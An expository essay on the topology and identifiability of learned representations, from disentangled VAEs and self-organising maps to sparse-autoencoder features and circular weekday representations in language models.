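We can measure the change in a picture by its pixel distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels. A small change of hue alters every pixel in the square. A square with side s has s² pixels, so if the colour of each one changes by ε, the distance is √(s²ε²) = sε. Pixel distance therefore changes with hue at a rate of s.

A small change in size alters only the edge of the square. Suppose brightness falls from full to zero across a band one pixel wide around the square, containing about 4s pixels. If the side grows by δ, each edge moves outwards by δ/2, and each pixel in the band brightens by about δ/2. The distance is √(4s × δ²/4) = δ√s, so the rate for size is √s.

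| Side of the square | Rate for hue | Rate for size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

The ratio doubles when the size grows fourfold. Changing the unit of hue or size multiplies a whole column by a constant, which can make the ratio 1 at side 10, but the ratio is then 2 at side 40.

Relabelling size nonlinearly, as t = 2√s, makes the two rates equal at every size. A small step in t changes s by √s times as much, so the rate for t is √s × √s = s, the same as the rate for hue. But both rates are still four times as high at side 40 as at side 10. Gupta and colleagues prove that relabelling hue and size separately can't make both rates constant, because relabelling hue can't cancel a dependence on size. A decoder with hue and size as its coordinates therefore can't be the local isometry that some identifiability proofs assume.

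The data may still single out hue and size. If the colour vectors of all hues have the same length, changing the hue moves the vector at right angles to itself, while increasing the size adds more of the existing colour at the edge. The two changes therefore alter the picture in perpendicular directions, as Simon and colleagues require. They do not require the rates of change to be equal. But their theorem for dependent factors excludes the full colour wheel, just as it excludes the mug's full turn.

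Gupta and colleagues also measured the rates in pictures from their own data set, FactoShapes. The rate for hue grew as s^1.05 and the rate for size as s^0.56, close to the predicted s and √s. The exponent for size depends on how the program draws edges. If the blurred band widened in proportion to the shape, the rate for size would be constant, and the ratio of the two rates would grow fourfold, as the size does.

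### Domains, identifications and local scales

Gupta and colleagues describe a factor space by its domains, identifications and local scales. A domain is the set of values a factor can take, such as a circle for hue. An identification joins combinations of values that produce the same picture. The local scale of a factor is how fast the picture changes as the factor changes, and it can differ from point to point.

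If the square can shrink to nothing, all hues give the same black picture at size 0. This identification collapses the circle of hues there to a point, which closes one end of the cylinder and turns it into a disk. The local scale of hue also falls to zero there. Other identifications don't affect the local scales. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, but its picture keeps changing at the usual rate while it turns.

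Spaces with the same topology can have different local scales. A flat disk and a cone without its base are homeomorphic, because we can press the cone flat. But a ring at distance r from the centre of the disk has length 2πr, while a ring at distance r from the tip of the cone has length 2πkr, where k is less than 1.

Distance from the centre of the disk or the tip of the cone represents size, and direction represents hue. On the disk, the shortest path from a red object to a cyan one of the same size passes through the centre, so the object shrinks to nothing and grows back in the other colour. On a cone with k = 0.472, a value Gupta and colleagues used in their experiments, the shortest path goes around the side, so the object shrinks only to about 74% of its size and passes through the hues in between.

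### How FactoMap learns

The method that Gupta and colleagues propose, the Factor-Space Topographic Map or FactoMap, is a kind of self-organising map. Instead of an encoder and a decoder, it stores a prototype picture at each site of a lattice. The code of a picture is the site with the most similar prototype. Before training, the designer chooses the lattice and defines the distance between any two sites. Training then repeats these steps:

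1. Take a batch of 128 pictures and find the best-matching site b for each picture x.
2. Adjust the prototypes w_k to reduce Σₖ H(b, k) ‖x − w_k‖². The weight H(b, k) is large for sites k near b on the lattice and small for distant ones.
3. Narrow the neighbourhood in which H is large, until it reaches a fixed minimum.

Neighbouring sites learn from nearly the same pictures, so their prototypes become similar. The wide neighbourhood at the start sets the overall arrangement, and the narrower one later lets each prototype specialise.

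A test with hue alone shows how the lattice determines the topology. When Gupta and colleagues arranged 40 sites in an open line, two nearly identical reds from opposite ends of the hue scale matched sites 39 steps apart. On a ring, the same reds matched neighbouring sites. The obstruction to continuous encoders doesn't apply directly to FactoMap, because choosing the most similar prototype is not a continuous operation. However, the code on the open line still has a large jump at red.

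### Cone, cylinder and grid

For the main comparison, Gupta and colleagues generated 100,000 pictures with independent, uniformly distributed hues and sizes. The largest object was twice the size of the smallest. They trained FactoMap on three lattices of 800 prototypes each, with 40 sites for hue and 20 for size. The grid was open in both directions. The cylinder closed the hue direction into rings of equal length. The cone also had closed rings, but the longest was about twice as long as the shortest, in line with the rate for hue.

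No object had size 0, so the cone lattice omitted the tip. This gave it the same topology as the cylinder, and only the distances differed. A cone isn't exactly the right surface either, because with rates s and √s the distance from the tip grows as s^1.5 while the length of a ring grows as s. But over this range of sizes, the ring lengths differ from a cone's by only about 3%.

The comparison used three scores, each with a best value of 1. InfoM is high if each coordinate carries information about only one factor, InfoC if each factor's information lies in only one coordinate, and InfoE if a linear model can predict the factors from the whole code. The cone did best. The grid scored between 0.66 and 0.76, and the cylinder scored lower than the grid on all three, between 0.53 and 0.70.

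This order is surprising because the grid, unlike the cylinder, cuts the colour wheel open. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the lattice must also give hue more room at larger sizes. If they are right, correct topology with wrong distances can be worse than wrong topology. But the mismatch in these data was modest, since the ratio of the two rates rises by only about 40% when size doubles.

Training could also explain part of the result. A cylinder can twist without tearing, so hue and size may run diagonally across it. The corners of a grid may make some of these arrangements harder to reach. The spacing of the sites also matters because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, rescaling all lattice distances has the same effect as changing the width of the neighbourhood. In all three cases that width ended at 2 lattice units. Neighbouring hues on the cone were about 1.4 units apart at the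 small end and 2.8 at the large end. If they were 1 unit apart on the cylinder, each prototype there learned from a wider range of hues. A cylinder with longer rings would test whether the taper itself helps.

Gupta and colleagues report that neither hue nor size varied systematically along the grid's axes, so a score of about 0.7 doesn't mean that a person can interpret the coordinates.

The cone matches the pictures only partly. In the pictures' colours, the vector for yellow is √2 times as long as the one for red, so changing the hue also changes the brightness. As a result, steps in hue and size are not perpendicular, which FactoMap cannot represent.

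One recent preprint shows that FactoMap works here on two factors in simple synthetic pictures, using a lattice that the designers supplied by hand.

The method does not estimate the topology or the rates from data. The lattice also grows quickly with the number of factors. Adding horizontal and vertical position, with 20 sites each, would require 320,000 prototypes of 12,288 numbers, or almost four billion numbers in total.

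### A hue coordinate that covers half the colour wheel

Gupta and colleagues trained β-VAEs with four latent coordinates on the same pictures, using seven values of β. At β = 0.3, InfoM was close to perfect, at 0.98. To see what this score left out, they calculated the normalised mutual information between each factor and each coordinate, the share of the uncertainty about the factor that the coordinate removes. For hue, the β-VAE's two most informative coordinates reached 0.67 and 0.58, while FactoMap's circular coordinate reached 0.89.

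Latent traversals showed why. For every starting picture, changing the best hue coordinate moved the hue between green-cyan and red-magenta, passing through yellow and orange for some pictures and through blue and purple for others. Each traversal therefore covered only an arc of the colour wheel, and most values of the coordinate corresponded to two different hues.

The cosine of the hue angle has the same ambiguity between two hues, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Ten equal hue bins have a total uncertainty of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so a cosine would score about 1 − 1/3.32 = 0.70. The β-VAE's 0.67 is close to this, so its best hue coordinate did about as well as a cosine or sine alone can.

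InfoM doesn't reflect the problem, because both coordinates carry information about hue and little else. InfoC was lower, at 0.63, because hue was split between two coordinates. But InfoC depends only on how a factor's information is divided, so two coordinates that each determine the hue completely would score the same as two that each determine half of it. InfoC stayed near 0.62 for every β from 0.3 to 15, which suggests that tuning β doesn't solve the problem.

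The β-VAE's code still contained the hue. A linear classifier could recover the hue and size categories well from the whole code, with an InfoE of 0.95, while linear regression, which can't undo the wrap from 360° to 0°, reached only 0.79. If we treat the two hue coordinates as one block, much of FactoMap's advantage disappears. Its remaining advantage is a single circular coordinate that a person can read directly, which it has because its designers supplied a ring.

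### High scores without an orientation coordinate

The failure on dSprites was more serious, but the scores did not show it. A β-VAE with ten latent coordinates and β = 10 had an InfoM of 0.82 and an InfoC of 0.88 over all five factors. Gupta and colleagues then tested the same model on pictures in which only size and orientation varied. Only one coordinate was active, and it varied with size, while no coordinate varied with orientation.

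They attribute the high scores to averaging, in which well-separated factors, such as the two positions, make up for the others. Their results support this only weakly, because InfoM was just 0.67 when only the two positions varied. Part of that drop comes from the formula, which gives a score of 0 when a coordinate's information is spread evenly across the factors. An even spread is 20% per factor with five factors and 50% with two. If on average 85% of a coordinate's information concerns its main factor, InfoM is therefore 0.81 with five factors but 0.70 with two.

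The definitions explain this more directly. InfoM averages over the active coordinates, so a factor without a coordinate doesn't lower it. InfoC doesn't depend on how much information the code holds about a factor, so a barely recorded factor can still score well if what is recorded lies in one coordinate. InfoE does depend on that amount, and it was only 0.59 with regression and 0.39 with classification. Scores can also be too low. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that when one factor depends on another, regression-based scores such as DCI disentanglement can penalise an encoder that recovers its factors perfectly.

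The tests on pairs of factors can use too few pictures to estimate mutual information reliably. When only size and orientation vary, dSprites contains just 240. In that test, some coordinates appeared to have a normalised mutual information with size of up to 0.96, although they were inactive on the full data set and scored at most 0.20 there. Gupta and colleagues therefore use these tests only to see the general pattern.

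They suggest that the symmetries of the shapes cause the missing orientation coordinate, but they don't test this. The pictures of the square and the ellipse repeat within a full turn, but each shape's distinct pictures still form a circle. The space of shapes and orientations is therefore homeomorphic to three separate circles, as it would be without the symmetries. With them, one full turn of the recorded orientation goes around the square's circle four times, the ellipse's twice and the heart's once. Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, though, because the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues had two coordinates for orientation on the same data set.

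## Image generators and language models in use today

The models in the earlier cases were small, and the people testing them usually knew the true factors. Nobody has a list of the true factors for the image generators and language models now in use. The word "latent" has also changed its meaning. The latents of an image generator form a compressed picture. A language model has no latent variables in the strict sense, but researchers search its activations, the numbers its layers compute, for concepts much as they search latents for factors.

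### A latent grid instead of a list of factors

Most current image generators are latent diffusion models. Their training has two stages, which Dieleman (2025) describes in *Generative modelling in latent space*. An autoencoder first learns to encode and decode images. A diffusion model then learns to produce new codes by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The decoder turns the finished code into an image.

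In Dieleman's example, the encoder turns a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels (196,608 numbers) into a 32 × 32 grid with eight numbers at each position (8,192 numbers, 24 times fewer). Each grid position corresponds roughly to a block of 8 × 8 pixels, so if the mug slides eight pixels to the right, its pattern moves about one place across the grid. No single coordinate contains the mug's position, and changing one number mostly affects a small patch of the picture. Sliding the mug therefore acts on the code much like the shift operator of Bouchacourt and colleagues.

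Dieleman calls such latents "advanced pixels". Stable Diffusion is a widely used image generator. If we display the first three principal components of its latents as colours, we can still recognise the animals in the original pictures. The latent grid leaves out some detail of textures such as grass, but it doesn't capture what the picture is about.

The KL term does almost nothing to give the axes a meaning. Developers usually scale it down by several orders of magnitude, to a β far below 1, because at full strength it would badly degrade the reconstructions. Dieleman thinks it then mainly suppresses outliers and limits the scale of the latents. We can estimate the effect on the axes from the earlier example with squared singular values of 8 and 2. Rotating the axes by 45° increased the loss by 0.14 nats at β = 1, but at β = 0.001 it increases the loss by only about 0.0002 nats.

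Topology is not an obstacle here, because a code of 8,192 numbers has more than enough dimensions to contain the closed loop formed by photographs of a turning mug. Some recent autoencoders are even built to favor equivariance under rotation and rescaling, but their designers want codes that a diffusion model can learn easily rather than coordinates that a person can read.

### Looking for concepts inside the diffusion network

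Semantic factors are easier to find in the activations of the diffusion network. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates an activation x by a sum

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c

Each D is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary, and the coefficients z are nonnegative and mostly zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a feature. To test whether a feature represents a concept, they add more of its direction to the activation (steering) and let the network finish the picture, or they set its coefficient to zero.

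Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three stages of noise removal. One feature from the early, noisy stage was active over a cat's whole face, and steering it changed all of it, including the fur pattern. Steering an eye feature from a less noisy stage changed only the eyes' shape and colour. Kong and colleagues also combined features from two stages to replace a cup with a different one and remove its ice cubes at the same time.

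They also measured how far these effects spread. The table gives the average share of the picture that the strongest feature influenced, and the perceptual change after they switched that feature off in images for 10,000 prompts.

| Stage | Share of the picture | Change after switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise (step 899) | 0.53 | 0.220 |
| Middle (step 500) | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| Nearly finished (step 100) | 0.27 | 0.002 |

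Kong and colleagues take this as support for a hierarchy, with abstract concepts at the noisy stages and details at the later ones. But the timing could explain part of the last column, because an early change leaves many steps that can each enlarge its effect, whatever the feature represents.

A more practical test was to suppress nudity in pictures generated from prompts designed to produce it. On one collection of these prompts, the share of pictures flagged by a nudity detector fell from 88.1% to about 1%, and ordinary pictures got hardly any worse. Kong and colleagues say their method gives the best results on all four benchmarks, but in their table other methods do better on two. The steering still works well, but a direction can be useful for removing nudity without being a factor that generated the data, because it may change several things that usually occur together.

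### Identifiable concepts through causal minimality

Kong and colleagues also offer a theorem that would close this gap. It relies on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the observations. In their model, a higher-level concept is the effect of its parts. Wheels, a frame and handlebars are the "parents" of the concept "bicycle", which exists only if they are arranged correctly. The model generates an image in the reverse order, starting from the text prompt, then sampling abstract visual concepts, more detailed ones, and finally the pixels.

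The theorem assumes that the true model meets four conditions:

- **Informativeness.** At every level, the concepts and some independent noise correspond one-to-one with the image, smoothly in both directions.
- **Smooth density.** The distribution of the detailed concepts, given the more abstract ones, is smooth.
- **Sufficient variability.** Changing a higher-level concept changes the distribution of its parts in enough different ways. The iVAE makes a similar demand on its labels.
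- **Sparse connectivity.** For every part, there is some set of higher-level concepts that have this part, and no other, in common.

Suppose a second model produces the same distribution of images, meets the first two conditions and gives each concept no more parents than the true model does. Then the concepts of the two models match one-to-one at every level, up to their order and an invertible relabelling of each concept. The proof starts from the text and works down the levels. Each text variable identifies the group of top-level concepts it influences, but may leave the concepts within that group mixed together. The overlaps between these groups then isolate the individual concepts. Once the top-level concepts are identified, they are used in place of the text to identify the level below.

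The bicycle example shows how strict the sparse connectivity condition is. If cars and bicycles have only wheels in common, the pair isolates "wheel". But if handlebars and frames of this kind occur only in bicycles, any set of concepts that has the frame in common also has the handlebars and wheels in common. The condition then fails, so the theorem doesn't show that the frame can be separated from the other parts. Kong and colleagues give a similar example: if a knight and a horse always appear together, a model learns them as one concept.

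The theorem also excludes cyclic factors, such as the angle of a turning mug. Each concept in the theorem is a real number, and no single real number can vary continuously with the angle and have a different value for every orientation. Using the angle's cosine and sine as two concepts doesn't help, because pairs that lie exactly on a circle have no smooth density in the plane.

The step from the theorem to Stable Diffusion is the weakest part of the argument. The theorem limits the number of parents of each concept, whereas the sparse autoencoders limit the number of features active at once. A feature that is rarely active can still depend on many others, and nobody knows how many parents the true concepts have. Kong and colleagues describe their procedure as an approximation, and they found that the results depend on the number of active features. With too many, the graph of concepts became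 dense and hard to interpret, and with too few, it no longer explained how the cat's face arose. Choosing the number that gives a readable graph is like choosing β by looking at the traversals.

The steering experiments also cannot confirm the theorem's guarantee, because the true concepts behind Stable Diffusion's training images are unknown. They do show that sparse features at different noise levels are good controls for image generation, which is useful even without the theorem.

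### Activations are not latent variables

An ordinary language model has no prior p(z) and doesn't average over possible values of z. It receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes its activations from them by fixed formulas, so the text determines their values. The last layer gives the probability of each possible next token.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, show what it takes to add a latent variable afterwards. A model may solve the same problem by several strategies, such as different sorting algorithms, without having a variable for the strategy. They therefore write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as

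p(y|x) = ∫ r(z|x) g(y|x, z) dz

where r chooses a strategy z and g writes the response. Because g starts as a copy of the original model, it already gives the right probabilities if it ignores z. The usual VAE objective is then at its best value from the start, and training leaves z unused. Altabaa and Lafferty avoided this by giving more weight to tokens that the original model found hard to predict, since these are often the places where strategies diverge. On artificial tasks with known strategies, the new variable then matched the strategies. A classifier could already read the strategies from the original activations, so the information was present before anyone added z.

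Reading concepts from activations raises the same questions of identifiability, separation and global coordinates as reading them from latent variables. Because the network goes on computing with its activations, researchers have an additional test, which is to change an activation and see whether the answer changes as it should.

### Why one direction cannot hold a cycle

Much of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In its strict form, the hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction, a single number along that direction gives the amount of the concept, and an activation is a sum of a few such directions.

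Days of the week are a problem for the strict form. They fit on a line, say from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7, but Sunday and Monday are then at opposite ends, and no operation that replaces t by at + b can move every day to the next. Seven repetitions would have to return each day to itself, which requires a⁷ = 1, so a = 1. The seven repetitions then add 7b in total, so b = 0 and the operation does nothing. In a plane, the days can be spaced evenly around a circle, and a rotation by 360°/7 moves each day to the next. A model could also store each day in its own direction, but then Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

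For a concept that varies continuously around a cycle, such as hue, the topological obstruction makes the line impossible even without this requirement.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in existing models. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because the cosine of an angle nearly determines its sine. To find candidates, they grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, three groups formed rings for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 by an irreducibility score.

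### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and counted the correct answers, because a ring in a plot doesn't show that the model uses the ring.

| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the task, so the rings alone are not enough. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the ring:

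1. They reduced the activations at the word for the day to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to the seven points of a regular heptagon on the unit circle.
2. They replaced the point for the actual day, such as Monday, with the point for another day.
3. They set everything outside this plane to its average over all prompts, so that the model could not recover the original day from another part of the activation.
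4. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the original answer to the answer for the new day.

In the early layers, changing only the circular part of the activation had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about a different day. A further test varied the point's position across the whole plane, both inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the angle.

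The ring that the sparse autoencoder found without labels also worked, and it transferred better between layers. Engels and colleagues fitted one ring directly to layer 8 of Mistral and another within the sparse autoencoder's plane. At layer 8, the directly fitted ring shifted the answer slightly more (2.58 against 2.01 on the model's internal scale). When they used the same rings at layer 6, the directly fitted ring had no useful effect, while the autoencoder's ring still shifted the answer by 2.32.

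These experiments show that the two models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add days by moving around it. According to Feucht and colleagues (2026), Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, and a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using that circle to compute.

### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues found mostly empty space between neighbouring days on the circle formed by activations for the days of the week. When they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations moved slightly towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. They concluded that the model's circle represents time as continuous.

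*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) disputes this. Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday activations of Llama 3.1 8B and moved along it in equal steps. When they changed an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between. The model was also least sensitive to small changes at the seven weekdays. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity around activations that occur in practice, so this pattern suggests that the model rarely uses the parts of the curve between weekdays.

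They also looked for anything that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours.
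- **Uncertainty.** With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved inwards, towards the centre of the ring, as the two days became equally likely. It stayed in line with one of them and didn't move round to a point between them.
- **Ordinary text.** In tens of thousands of excerpts from the web, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers removed this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

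The result is strong for time of day, where the intervention had a clear comparison. The sensitivity pattern is less certain, because it comes partly from the model's scores for the weekday names and the causes of low sensitivity are poorly understood. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim also point out that weekdays are discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

If they are right, the best-known ring in a language model, the days of the week, doesn't have the topology of a circle, because seven separate points contain no loop that can't be shrunk to a point. The distances between the points still arrange them in a circle, which explains why one direction is not enough for moving from day to day.

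### Curves for colours, dates and years

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a general account of such shapes. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, and assume that the values and their representations correspond one-to-one and continuously. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, the correspondence is a homeomorphism, so a cyclic feature must form a loop and a feature with seven values must form seven points. These shapes follow from the assumption and are not a discovery about language models, so they need to be checked in each case.

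Their examples are consistent with it. An OpenAI model that converts text into 3,072 numbers arranged colour names in a loop, in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates of a year in another loop. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a bent curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The loops are far from round, and even the weekday ring bends in a third dimension that isn't visible in a flat plot. Modell and colleagues suggest that the curves bend because passing through more dimensions lets later layers compute more functions of a value with linear operations.

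Their main theorem concerns length. Take two representations u and v of length 1, and let d be the distance between the values they stand for. The squared distance between the representations is

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

where cos(u, v) is the cosine of the angle between them. Modell and colleagues assume that for nearby values this cosine equals g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from g(0) = 1. For a short step, ‖u − v‖² is then about −2g′(0)d², so the representation stretches every short step by the same factor, √(−2g′(0)). A path of any length is made of short steps, so its length grows by this factor too.

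The assumption is strong because it requires g to be the same everywhere. In the coloured-square pictures, a step in hue changed the pixels more for large squares than for small ones, so a fixed distance for hue would not match the pixel changes. One can always redefine the distances to fit the representation, but they may then no longer match what people mean by similar colours.

### How sparse autoencoders cut a curve into pieces

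A sparse autoencoder has only straight directions, so it needs several to represent a curve. For example, four directions (right, up, left and down) can reproduce every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, using at most two at a time. If the penalty is the sum of the coefficients, it averages 4/π, or about 1.27. With eight evenly spaced directions, the average for an ideal code falls to 1.05, and with twenty, to 1.01. Extra directions therefore keep lowering the loss, but by less and less. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports this effect in trained sparse autoencoders, and warns that they may use directions to cover a curve instead of representing rarer features.

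In an arrangement called tiling, each direction responds only to a short arc of a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found tiling in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, when it broke text into lines of fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens. Gurnee and colleagues report that it adds up the token lengths and stores the count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Families of sparse features divide this curve into sections. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place.

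Someone looking at one of these features sees a detector for a certain range of counts and may not notice that it belongs to a scale. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the analysis on openly available models and reports features whose activity rises and falls with position in the line. It also finds that automatically generated labels often fail to describe what these features do.

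Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish tiling from capture, in which one small, fixed group of directions represents the whole curve. On artificial mixtures of known shapes, a sparse autoencoder captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. It broke them into unrelated pieces when fewer could be active, and many redundant features responded to each point when more could. In practice, they find a mixture of capture and tiling, so the shape is rarely visible in any single feature.

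This explains some known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Two training runs can divide the same circle into different arcs, so they learn different features even though both reconstruct the circle equally well. This is the same ambiguity as in the rotated Gaussian, but within one concept. Steering with a single feature also tends to fail because it moves the activation in a straight line off the curve, just as changing the sine of an angle without changing the cosine moves a point off the circle.

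Bhalla and colleagues can often recover the shapes by grouping features by how they occur together. Features that tile one curve may rarely be active at the same time, so the method also looks for this pattern. A person would then interpret each group as a single unit. They caution that the grouping is unreliable because many features respond to a mixture of things, and that it is still partly a hope that these shapes are manifolds.

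### How much topology has helped

Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, is sceptical of the topological approach. His 2014 blog post on neural networks and topology inspired the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025). In a May 2025 Hacker News discussion of the essay, he wrote that he had tried hard to understand neural networks through topology and had found it useful in places, but after a decade he "just [hadn't] gotten that much traction out of it". He reported much more success with linear features and with circuits, the networks of connected features that carry out a computation.

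The recent work mostly supports his view. Engels and colleagues found their rings using the linear directions of a sparse autoencoder and tested them by changing the model's activations within a flat plane. The evidence about the gaps between weekdays came from measurements of distance and sensitivity, which are not topological properties.

Olah added in the same discussion that linear representations don't have to conflict with manifolds. A circle lies in a plane, and an activation can still be a sum of vectors from such planes and along single directions. Engels and colleagues likewise reject only the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. Olah also co-authored the study of line breaks in Claude, published five months after his comment, in which the curves were essential to explaining the computation.

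His objection is about what helps researchers understand a network, and it doesn't affect the impossibility results. If a model represents hue continuously and gives every hue its own value, no single direction can represent hue, and a researcher who knows this can look for a plane from the start. Experiments like those on the weekdays can test whether a particular model represents hue that way.
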